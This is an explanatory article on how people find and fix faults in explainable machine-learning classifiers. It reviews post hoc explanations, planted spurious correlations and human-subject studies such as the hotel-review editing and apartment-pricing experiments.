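# How well people find and correct errors in explainable AI models, and how debugging access can be misused

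## Explainable models and the steps of debugging them

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain to people how a model reaches its outputs. A person who can see what an output depends on may notice a fault and repair it. A fault is a defect in the data, the model or the input that causes wrong outputs or misleading associations. Experiments can test whether people manage to find and repair faults this way. Debugging access also creates a security risk, because the permissions that let someone repair a model can also let them push it toward ends that nobody approved.

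Most of the experiments concern classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as an email to "work" or "personal", or an x-ray to a grade of arthritis. Developers collect examples with the correct answers (labels) attached, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how inputs turn into outputs, until the outputs closely match the labels. The developers then measure accuracy on held-out examples, which they kept out of training. But these usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so a quirk of the collection inflates the score on both. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

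### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

An explainable model is one that people can inspect, either because its workings are readable or because a separate method explains it. A linear model is the simplest readable case. It multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed number, the coefficient, and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In a text classifier, each x might record whether a certain word occurs, and the w beside it is how far that word pushes the text toward a category. A person can therefore read the whole model by reading its coefficients. Models that can be read in this way are usually called interpretable models, and they also include small decision trees and short lists of if-then rules. But they quickly become hard to read as they grow. With hundreds of features, a reader can still look up one coefficient but can hardly grasp how they all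 work together. Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject, would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very sparse regressions and very short trees, if for anything at all.

A deep neural network may perform millions of multiplications for a single output, too many for a person to follow directly. People instead rely on post hoc explanations, which describe the model's behaviour and are produced by a separate method after training. Some of these methods examine the network's internal quantities, while others only alter the input and record how the output changes.

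Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued against relying on explanations of black box models where decisions deeply affect people's lives. Her main point is that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it and could replace it. A simpler explanation therefore differs from the model somewhere, and the reader may not know where. She gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone leaving jail will be arrested again. The model uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race in the data, an explanation based on race could imitate the predictions well while describing a computation the model never performs. Someone debugging with such an explanation may report a fault that the model does not have, or miss one that it does, and has to troubleshoot the explanation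 as well as the model.

Some evidence supports post hoc explanation. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested their post hoc method, LIME, on two kinds of classifier that they had restricted to at most ten features per prediction, so that they knew which features counted. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. However, they could run this test only on models that people can read without LIME, which excludes large neural networks. Interpretable models and post hoc methods also overlap to some extent. Molnar points out that multiplying each feature value in a linear regression by its coefficient, and subtracting the average effect, yields Shapley values, which most people regard as a post hoc method.

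Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, for example by listing the few words that moved a post into a category. A global explanation describes the whole model, as a full table of coefficients does. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, surveyed 15 studies of language-processing models and found that people have to work through many local explanations before they learn much about the whole model, while global summaries of a complex model can be too coarse to reveal less obvious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tried a compromise, an algorithm that picks a small, varied set of local explanations for a person to read.

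### Four forms of explanation

**Coefficients.** *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, an older documentation page for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes about 18,000 posts from 20 internet discussion groups. For each of four groups, it lists the ten words with the largest coefficients in a simple classifier. The list for atheism includes "atheists" and "god", but also "keith", "livesey" and "caltech", which look like traces of particular posters and a university. On the current page, *Real world datasets*, the same exercise gives "edu" and nine words like "of", "to" and "the". Although every coefficient is open to view in both versions, a reader learns almost nothing from the newer list.

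**Feature attributions.** These are scores for the parts of an input, each indicating how much that part contributed to the output. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate them with a patient whom a model classes as having flu: sneezing and headache count toward the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. To explain one text, LIME deletes words at random to make many variants, runs the classifier on each, and looks for a simple linear model g that makes this sum small:

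Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the classifier, z is a variant of the text, z′ records which words the variant keeps, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the variant moves further from the original. A cap on the number of words keeps g short enough to read. The coefficients of g are the attributions, which hold only near that one text. For images, the attributions usually appear as highlighted regions. Rudin objects that a highlight shows which region mattered but not how the network used it.

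**Concepts.** A concept bottleneck model predicts human-named concepts and then computes its output from them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained one to grade arthritis from knee x-rays. A first network g turns the image x into ten clinical measurements, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and a second function f turns those measurements into a grade, so the output is f(g(x)). A radiologist can see that the model registered a bone spur, but how the spur affected the grade is harder to read because f is itself a small neural network. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) also allows the second stage to be either a readable function or a black box.

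An explanation can also identify the training examples that influenced a prediction. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates how giving one training example slightly more weight would change a model's parameters and, through them, a prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) turns this estimate into a score for each example. Removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in the prediction, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. When a spam filter lets an advertisement through, the highest-scoring example might be a similar advertisement that someone labelled as ordinary mail.

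### The debugging loop

Debugging with explanations is a loop of five steps. The system explains some of its outputs, a person inspects the explanations, that person gives feedback, a developer or an automatic routine updates the model, and someone checks whether the update helped before the next round begins. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni count three steps (explain, give feedback, update). Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, count two (a debugging session and an update). This section treats inspection and checking as separate steps because errors occur in both.

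The feedback people can give depends on the explanation they see. They can strike out a word if they are shown word scores, or correct a label if they are shown influential examples. In EluciDebug, an email sorter that Kulesza and colleagues built in 2015, users saw how much each word counted toward "work" or "personal" and changed the weights themselves. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) treats EluciDebug as the proof of concept for the approach and repeats its design principles, including that users should be able to undo a change easily and see its effect.

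Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni group the ways of updating a model into three types. The first is to change the parameters directly, as EluciDebug did, which is quick but requires parameters that people can understand. The second is to edit the training data and retrain, which works for any model. The third is to change the training process, for example by adding a penalty whenever the model uses a part of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that such a penalty does not necessarily lead the model to the right reasons, since it may rely on another accidental clue instead. Repairs to single predictions can also add up to a worse model overall, which is another reason the final check is important.

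Developers, domain experts and end users all take part in debugging. Developers train the model and organise the debugging, and they often inspect the explanations too. Domain experts help when the developers don't know enough about the subject to judge the explanations. For example, a machine-learning engineer can seldom tell whether a phrase in a medical record should matter, so the team asks a doctor. End users see the explanations once the model is in use, as when an email program suggests a folder, shows why, and lets the user object. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider it safer to rely on developers and experts, because implausible explanations damage end users' trust, though they acknowledge that some faults can be found only with end users' help. In each case, the developers decide what kind of feedback the system accepts, and therefore how much of the model a doctor or an email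 user can change.

### A classifier that sorts posts by topic

Five of the 15 studies in that survey used the newsgroup posts, which contain many accidental clues to a post's topic. For example, certain punctuation marks appear more often under one topic because of the writing habits of the people who posted there, and a classifier can learn to sort posts by those marks.

Suppose a few regulars in the motorcycle group end every message with a row of tildes. A developer trains a classifier and gets a high score on held-out posts, some of which the same regulars wrote. For a post about brakes, correctly filed under motorcycles, LIME gives its highest score to the tildes and a much lower one to "brake". A person with no knowledge of machine learning can see that tildes have nothing to do with motorcycles, but has to look at the word scores to find the problem, because the predicted topic is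 correct. That person strikes out the tildes, and the developer deletes them from the training posts and retrains the classifier. Accuracy on held-out posts may then drop because the classifier can no longer use the tildes, so testing it on text that other people wrote elsewhere is more informative. In the next round, the regulars' names may have the highest scores, and someone has to strike those out as well.

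Ribeiro and colleagues carried out nearly this procedure on posts about Christianity and atheism, where the clues came mostly from message headers and posters' names. The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Their classifier got 94% of held-out posts right, but only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects (819 for each), when guessing would give 50%. The researchers then hired online workers with no expertise in machine learning, showed each worker up to ten scored words in each of ten posts, and retrained the classifier without the words that the worker rejected. Ten people worked in the first round. In the second and third rounds, five new people worked on each classifier from the previous round, which produced 250 classifiers in the end. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know that those pages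 existed.

The example is an easy one because a developer who distrusted punctuation could delete all of it before training, without any explanation or helpers. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report the criticism that much of the research tests people on similarly obvious faults.

### Four abilities

"Finding" and "fixing" errors can each mean two things. Finding an error can mean noticing a wrong output, which takes knowledge of the task and perhaps nothing else. For example, a reader who sees a post about carburettors filed under baseball can tell that the classifier got it wrong without knowing why.

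Noticing that a model relies on the wrong evidence is harder than noticing wrong outputs, because every output a person sees may be correct, as with the post about brakes. Pesenti and colleagues mention x-ray classifiers that reach high accuracy by using background cues that accompany a diagnosis but don't cause it, a problem that can't be seen from accuracy figures. The term "detection" covers noticing both wrong outputs and wrong evidence, and a person may be able to do one but not the other.

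Correcting an output changes one answer but leaves the model the same. If the radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a blemish in the image, she can change that value, and the second stage computes a new grade. The next image with such a blemish may still cause the same error. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports the same kind of edit on an image classifier that works from a written caption. Adding one concept can correct a wrong answer without changing the classifier. The researchers took the added concept from the correct category, so whoever makes such an edit must already know a good deal about the answer.

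Correcting a model means changing how it will treat inputs that nobody has looked at yet, which good feedback alone does not do. Pesenti and colleagues had 713 people judge boxes that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, and move the misplaced ones. The classifier was fictitious, so the experiments measure how well people give feedback, not whether a model would improve from it. A better model also does not always score higher on the available examples. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier on posts from which they had removed many of the accidental clues by hand. It scored 69.0% on the outside web pages, compared with 57.3% for the original. On held-out posts it scored 88.6%, compared with 94.0% for the original, so a developer who had only those posts would have rejected the repaired classifier.

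## What counts as a fault, and how studies test whether people find it

The broad definition of a fault given earlier, which covers misleading associations as well as wrong outputs, follows *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020). Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni adopted it for their survey. They note that other researchers had used "bug" for programming mistakes, or only for test errors that are especially damaging or hard to explain.

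Adebayo and colleagues sort faults by the place where the defect enters. In a standard classifier there are three such places, which two lines are enough to show:

training: find the θ that makes L(X, Y; θ) as small as possible

prediction: y = f(x; θ)

X and Y are the training examples and their labels, L measures how far the outputs are from the labels, θ stands for the model's parameters, and x is a new input. A defect in X or Y is a fault in the training data. The researchers created one by placing every bird in their training images against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, and another by giving a tenth of the images the wrong label. A defect in θ is a fault in the model, such as when a programming error resets some of the trained parameters to their starting values. A defect in x is a fault in the input. The model may be sound, but the input shows a dog breed that was not in the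 training data, or is an image prepared differently from the training images. Each fault needs a different repair; for example, retraining on better data would not fix a wrongly prepared image.

One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, called the scheme "neither sound nor complete" in a published review. The reviewer considered it incomplete because developers often train a network on a large unlabelled collection before they train it on labelled examples, and a bad collection can cause faults that fit none of the scheme's categories. The reviewer considered it unsound because some failures fit more than one category. When a model fails on an adversarial example (an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a model fail), it is unclear whether to blame the model or its training data. Adebayo and colleagues concede that their scheme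 covers only standard training on labelled examples and may not fit faults with several causes.

Later work reveals another gap in the scheme. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) examines models in which one part selects a piece of the input and another part classifies the input from that piece alone. The selecting part can introduce a spurious correlation even when the dataset is clean, so searching the training data would not reveal it. These gaps matter little in an experiment where researchers plant one fault and know where it is. They matter more to someone tracing an unexplained failure, especially in a current language model, because most of its training happens at the stage the scheme leaves out.

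### Right answers for bad reasons, and real patterns that look wrong

Suppose a classifier estimates a child's stage of development from x-rays of the hand, and correctly assigns an x-ray to "pre-puberty" because of a hospital tag in the corner. Under the 2020 definition this is a fault, since the association with the tag will cause errors elsewhere. Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, his doctoral thesis, gives a narrower definition, under which a fault occurs when

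‖f(x) − y‖ ≥ τ

Here y is the true answer and τ is a tolerance that the user chooses. If a house is worth $100,000 and the user accepts errors of less than $10,000, an estimate of $95,000 is fine and an estimate of $50,000 is a fault. By this rule, the x-ray classifier has no fault until it misclassifies an image.

The narrower definition is easier to apply because anyone with the true answers can check it. But that check won't reveal a spurious correlation present in both the training and test data, which is common according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). A fault can even raise the score. For *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs only to recordings of happy speech. Their emotion classifier's score for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943,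 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The broader definition is more useful for research on explanations, since nobody needs an explanation to find an output that disagrees with a known answer.

The opposite problem arises when a model uses a real pattern that looks irrelevant. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) worked with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. One explanation highlighted "My" and "family" as signs of a fake. A reader might well strike out those words as irrelevant, but the researchers suggest that fake reviews may tend to mention outside matters instead of details of the hotel. The classifiers were right almost 90% of the time, while people are right about 60% of the time on this task, so readers are poor judges of which words are relevant.

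Adebayo's thesis offers a test that does not depend on appearances. A feature is spurious if the strength of its correlation with the label changes widely from one setting to another:

|r₁ − r₂| ≥ τ

In his example, a hospital tag has a correlation of 0.8 with pneumonia in one hospital's x-rays and 0 in another's, where the x-rays carry no tags. The test requires data from a second place, which a team may not have. It can also miss a spurious signal or reject a real one. If both hospitals tagged their sickest patients, the tag would look sound, while a real symptom may be a good sign of a disease in one population and a weak one in another. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, accept that somebody who knows the subject ultimately has to decide.

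### Natural and planted faults

Some researchers look for faults already in a dataset, such as the accidental clues in the newsgroup posts. These faults are realistic, but nobody has a full list of them. If a participant reports something the researchers had not noticed, the researchers can't easily tell whether it is a real fault or a false alarm.

Other studies plant a fault, so the experimenter knows the right answer in advance. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list several ways to do this in text classifiers, such as training on very few examples, flipping some of the labels, or testing the model on a kind of text it was not trained for. They also suggest inserting decoy words into the training texts, as researchers have done with decoys in images. However, a planted fault may be stronger or more visible than faults that arise by themselves, which would make the test less realistic.

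A planted pattern is also no use unless the model has picked it up. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues checked this by giving their bird-and-dog classifier pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them. It assigned 97% of these to the class that went with the background. In 2022 they introduced a more general check, the spurious score. They had trained models on hand x-rays, knee x-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding one of three signals to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. To compute the score, they take images that lack the signal and that the model does not already assign to that class, add the signal, and count how many images switch to the class. With the tag and the pre-puberty class, this is

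score = P( f(x + tag) = pre-puberty, given that f(x) ≠ pre-puberty )

Say a model assigns 200 untagged x-rays to classes other than pre-puberty. The researchers paste the tag onto all of them, and the model then assigns 180 to pre-puberty. Its score is 180/200 = 0.90, so they call it spurious, as they do any model that scores above 0.85. They call a model normal only if it scores below 0.1 for every class and each of the three signals.

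The test is restricted to images outside the class because images already in it would inflate the score. For a model that ignores the tag completely, adding 50 x-rays it had already assigned to pre-puberty would raise the score from zero to 50/250 = 0.20, because all 50 would stay in that class.

The two thresholds are far apart. A model that changes its prediction for half of the images when the tag appears counts as neither spurious nor normal, so the comparison excludes it. The results therefore cover only models that depend on a signal almost completely or hardly at all, which is probably the easiest contrast for an explanation to reveal.

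### What participants see and what they know

Researchers often show different groups the same model in different ways, because if the groups saw different models, any difference between their results could come from the models rather than the explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this with models that estimate apartment prices. A group that sees only the model's outputs serves as the control.

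Even this comparison has a weakness, because people who see explanations may pay more attention to the task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments with 1,150 online participants and controls for this by giving some of them explanations that carry no information. These participants became worse at predicting the classifier's decisions, so merely having an explanation does not account for the gains that good ones produce. In the bias-detection scenario, participants could draw on what they already knew about the animals in the pictures, and the classifier got half of the examples right and half wrong.

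What an experiment measures depends heavily on how much participants know about the fault. Someone told that a model may rely on hospital tags only has to check the tags. People who receive a finished model usually get no such hint and must search through tags, stripes, blur and anything else that might correlate with the label. For this reason, the 2022 study randomly chose one group of participants to be told about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. General knowledge also matters. The 200 participants ranged from 30 machine-learning researchers to 52 people unfamiliar with the subject. One of the NeurIPS reviewers had complained that the 2020 study said too little about such differences, or about what participants knew of the training data.

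A study should also include a sound model, because otherwise a participant who rejects everything would seem to have found every fault. Adebayo and colleagues included a model without a planted fault in both of their studies to see whether people accepted it. Explanations can contain similar errors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of how well language models explain their own answers, calls an explanation a "spurious attribution" if it names a feature with no influence on the output, and a "critical omission" if it leaves out a feature with real influence. Someone who trusts a spurious attribution may raise a false alarm, and someone who trusts an explanation with a critical omission may miss a fault.

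Many studies of debugging involve no people. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe simulations in which a program supplies the feedback. Koh and Liang, for example, flipped 10% of the labels in a training set and then restored the true label whenever their method picked out a wrong one. Simulation is quick and cheap, and it lets researchers test far more cases than volunteers could. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covers more than 145,000 explanations, using language models to read them and predict what another model will do. When a program always gives the right correction, a simulation shows how much a repair method could achieve with perfect feedback, but not whether people, who get tired or distracted and make mistakes, would provide it.

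Studies with real people are smaller, and each way of recruiting has drawbacks. Early researchers could watch participants closely in a laboratory but never had as many as 100. Online platforms supply more people, but the quality of their answers varies. Recent studies can still be small. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) relies on six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked concepts as spurious. Six sessions can show that the procedure works with real people, but they provide little evidence of how often a radiologist or an ordinary user would mark the right concepts.

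### Three measures of what an explanation can reveal

An explanation that looks the same for a sound model and a faulty one cannot help anyone tell them apart. The 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues uses this idea to define three measures, none of which requires participants. They work as follows when the hospital tag is the signal.

| Measure | Explanation under test | Compared with | What a high score means |
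|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Faulty model, x-ray with tag | An ideal map that highlights only the tag | The explanation reveals the tag |
| Cause for concern | Faulty model, x-ray without tag | Sound model, same x-ray | The explanation gives no warning |
| False alarm | Sound model, x-ray with tag | Faulty model, same x-ray | The explanation suggests a fault that the sound model does not have |

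Known-signal detection represents someone who already suspects the tag and picks images that contain it, while cause for concern represents someone who suspects nothing and looks at ordinary images. Of the three measures, only cause for concern has a name that can mislead. A high score is bad because it means the faulty model's explanations look just like a sound model's.

For feature attributions, the researchers use SSIM, an index of visual similarity, to compare the highlighted maps. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The simplest attribution method in the study rates each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the output. On the hand x-rays with the tag, this method scored 0.65 for known-signal detection, 0.37 for cause for concern and 0.51 for false alarm. Another method, guided backpropagation, scored 0.81, 0.75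 and 0.68 on the same measures. It was the best at revealing a tag that someone already suspected, but also the most likely to make a sound model look faulty. With the blurred background, none of the four attribution methods scored above 0.35 for known-signal detection on any of the three datasets.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret than the paper suggests. It concludes that attributions do not reveal an unknown tag, but on its own scale a score of 0.37 means that the two models' maps look only weakly alike, so the difference could serve as a warning. The conclusion may still be right in practice, because a person debugging a model sees only that model's maps and, without a sound model's maps for comparison, cannot know that they should look different.

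Visual similarity is a debatable measure. One NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 paper called its use ad hoc, and another asked what to conclude when it disagrees with other measures. One comparison in that paper gave two classifiers the same pictures of clothing, though only one had trained on such pictures. With the simple pixel method, their maps had a similarity of 0.57, but their rankings of the pixels had almost no correlation. The maps looked alike even though the models gave weight to different pixels. For explanations based on concepts or influential training examples, the 2022 paper instead uses a statistical test of whether two sets of scores differ.

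### What participants' answers can and cannot show

High scores on such measures do not guarantee that people will notice a fault, so researchers also have to record what people do. The simplest outcome to record is how far a participant's estimate deviates from the model's. If a participant sees that a model values an apartment at $1.5 million and then estimates $1.2 million, the deviation is $300,000. Across many participants, deviation shows how closely people follow a model when it is right and when it is wrong, but not why someone departed from its output. The participant may have spotted a fault, may distrust all such models, or may have known the neighbourhood and ignored the model.

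Willingness to deploy comes closer to a judgement of the whole model. In both Adebayo studies, participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model. But a low rating does not identify the fault, and someone who gives a 3 may have seen nothing wrong or may have seen a problem and thought it minor. The 2020 study therefore also asked for a reason, but a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that participants could apparently choose only one. Wrong outputs are more obvious than odd explanations, so people who had used both might have mentioned only the outputs. The reviewer suggested showing only images that the model classified correctly, which would leave the explanations as the only evidence of a fault.

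Asking people to name the fault removes some of this doubt. If a participant writes that the model relies on the bamboo, the researchers know what that person noticed. But the question can reveal the answer. The graduate students who marked concepts as spurious chose from those the system showed them, so they did not have to think of a suspicious concept themselves and could not mark one that was missing. An open question avoids the hint, but someone then has to judge whether a vague answer such as "it looks at the wrong part" counts.

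The most demanding outcome is repair, which Adebayo argues in his thesis is the real test of understanding. He takes the idea from a 2017 paper by Jonas and Kording, who applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor and proposed that a person understands a system if they can fix a broken one. He considers the objection that people often fix devices by restarting them, and replies that restarting is unreliable and won't prevent later breakdowns. That seems right for a device that keeps failing, but some crude fixes in machine learning last and require no understanding, such as deleting all punctuation from the newsgroup posts. A participant may also identify the fault exactly but see no improvement because the routine that updates the model handles the feedback badly. Researchers therefore can't tell whether the person or the routine was at fault in a failed repair unless the study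 also records what the participant noticed.

### Editing hotel reviews to lower a model's confidence

Arora and colleagues asked participants to apply what they had learned about a model by editing a review, rather than by predicting the model's output on new examples. Earlier studies had often used prediction, and explanations had rarely helped. The researchers suspected that prediction was too much to ask after a handful of examples. A person may learn that a certain word pushes a review toward "fake" and still be unable to work out how all the words in a review add up.

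The researchers randomly assigned the study's 173 online participants to seven groups. Each session lasted about 90 minutes and covered 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that people would not forget what they had learned. Participants first guessed whether the model had classified a review as genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident in its answer, and could watch the confidence change as they typed. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not change the experience that the review described. Most groups also saw highlighted words in the training reviews but not in the test reviews, so the test measured what people had learned rather than how well they could follow highlights.

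Two groups worked with a linear model, and one saw highlights based on its coefficients. The other five worked with BERT, a language model from 2018 that the researchers had trained further on hotel reviews. One of these groups saw no explanation, one saw LIME scores, and one saw integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the effects of small steps from a neutral input to the real one. For the last two groups, the researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT's answers on about 13,700 additional reviews, where it agreed with BERT 88.2% of the time. Both groups saw highlights based on this linear model's coefficients, and one also saw a list of 40 cue words, the 20 that counted most toward each answer. Drops in confidence are in percentage points.

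| Model | Explanation in training | Correct guesses | Average drop, training | Average drop, test | Test reviews that changed class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear | Coefficients | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
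| BERT | Imitator's coefficients | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT | Imitator's coefficients and cue words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses, which stayed close to chance even for the linear model. The groups did differ at editing, where the cue words brought the clearest gain. After adjusting for differences between the sets of test reviews, people shown the cue words lowered BERT's confidence by an estimated 14.3 points more than people given no explanations (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 19.9). LIME and integrated gradients brought no reliable benefit once the highlights were removed.

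The result for the linear model is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Arora and colleagues call the advantage of about 3 points in the test reviews statistically significant at the 5% level, but their reported interval, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero. The much larger advantage in training, when participants could see the coefficients as they edited, is not in doubt.

Participants paid attention to the highlights. They made between a third and a half of their edits to the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with the fifth or so expected if they had chosen words at random. The people who saw LIME scores followed them at least as closely as anyone, making 67% of their first substitutions on these words. They still did no better than the group without explanations, so their problem was what the highlights taught them, not a lack of attention.

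The study's relevance to debugging is limited because nobody asked participants whether the model was right to count "My" and "family" as signs of a fake. A successful edit therefore shows that someone knows what changes the output, but not that they have recognised a fault. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider fake reviews unsuitable for studying debugging by lay people, who are generally bad at spotting them and so can't judge which words should matter. Arora and colleagues chose the task for nearly the same reason, because people without firm expectations have to learn about the model from what they see. The skill they measured would also help someone writing fake reviews, since an edit that changes the output from "fake" to "genuine" gets the review past the filter.

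## Noticing that a single prediction is wrong

To notice that a particular output is wrong, a person has to compare it with the facts of the case and conclude that it can't be correct. Researchers usually also ask for a better answer, since otherwise they can't easily tell whether the person noticed anything. The hotel-review study did not test whether people can notice wrong outputs.

Noticing that a prediction is wrong differs from simulation, which means working out in advance what a model will predict. Someone who has memorised a pricing formula can simulate it perfectly without noticing that some of its prices are unrealistic. Still, it seems natural to expect that people who understand a model well enough to simulate it will also catch more of its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) examined both abilities in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*,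 which reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. The version published in 2021 gives the fullest account of the results.

### One set of prices, four presentations

In the first experiment, 1,250 online workers in the United States estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. They all saw eight facts about each apartment, including floor area and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Four groups also had help from a linear model, which used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. A fifth group of 252 people had no model.

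The two models predicted the same price for almost every apartment in the experiment, so that only the presentation differed between the groups. To do this, the researchers gave both models the same constant and the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, then fitted the other six coefficients. They rounded every price to the nearest $100,000 and chose apartments for which the rounded prices matched.

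Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed the model's price, saw it, and gave their own estimate. Simulation error is the size of the gap between the guess and the model's price. Deviation is again the gap between the model's price and the participant's own estimate.

The first ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary ones, and the groups' averages on them were as follows.

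| Model | Simulation error | Deviation | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible coefficients | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible coefficients | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden coefficients | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden coefficients | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

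People who saw two coefficients were by far the best at simulating the model, as the researchers had predicted. But they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. Participants would have done better to accept the two-feature model's prices, which were off by an average of about $178,000 on these apartments, than to adjust them.

### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

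The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large error. The two-feature model computes a price like this:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, even though they take up space that the single occupant or couple would presumably rather live in. The eight-feature model makes nearly the same mistake, and its prediction also rounds to $1.5 million.

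People who saw the coefficients deviated less from the inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003). The researchers had expected the opposite, because the "$350,000" beside "bathrooms" showed the cause of the error. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million.

The apartment was invented, so it has no true price, and the claim that the models overprice it rests on the researchers' judgement. That judgement is hard to dispute, and the sale of a real apartment supports it. The real apartment, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. People who saw coefficients estimated the real apartment's price less accurately than people who did not, and people with no model estimated it more accurately than people who had one.

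Oddly, the four groups did not differ in their deviation on this second apartment. One possible reason is that deviation ignores direction. A participant who adds $200,000 to an inflated price deviates as much as one who subtracts $200,000, though only the second is correcting the error. The two models also gave different prices for this apartment, which made the groups harder to compare. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues switched to a signed difference in their fourth experiment to see whether people went above or below the model's price.

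New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the second experiment divided all prices by ten, to bring them close to the American median, and recruited 750 new participants. Seeing the model's coefficients again made people less likely to depart from its price for the three-bathroom apartment, and again had no clear effect on deviation for the two-bathroom one.

### Information overload

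In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew that a model existed. They then saw the model's prices and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight of advice = |p₂ − p₁| / |m − p₁|

Here m is the model's price, p₁ the participant's first estimate and p₂ the revised one. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a model's price of $1.5 million and settles on $1.25 million has a weight of 0.5. Unlike deviation, the weight distinguishes people who moved toward the model's price from people who already agreed with it.

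This time, seeing the coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the two inflated prices. The researchers proposed two explanations for the change. One is information overload. People shown a formula have more to look at and may overlook that the apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom, whereas people who first estimate the price themselves have already had to look at the apartment. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess at the model's price while they gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's price more accurately, so on an overpriced apartment they had a higher number in front of them. In the third experiment, they saw their own first estimate instead.

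The fourth experiment was meant to distinguish between these explanations. It removed that anchor by dropping the guessing step, and it used only the two-feature model. For half of the 800 participants, a note marked the unusual apartments as possible outliers. A second invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, for which the formula gives $1.14 million. The table shows participants' average estimates.

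| Apartment | Visible coefficients, no note | Hidden coefficients, no note | Visible coefficients, note | Hidden coefficients, note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

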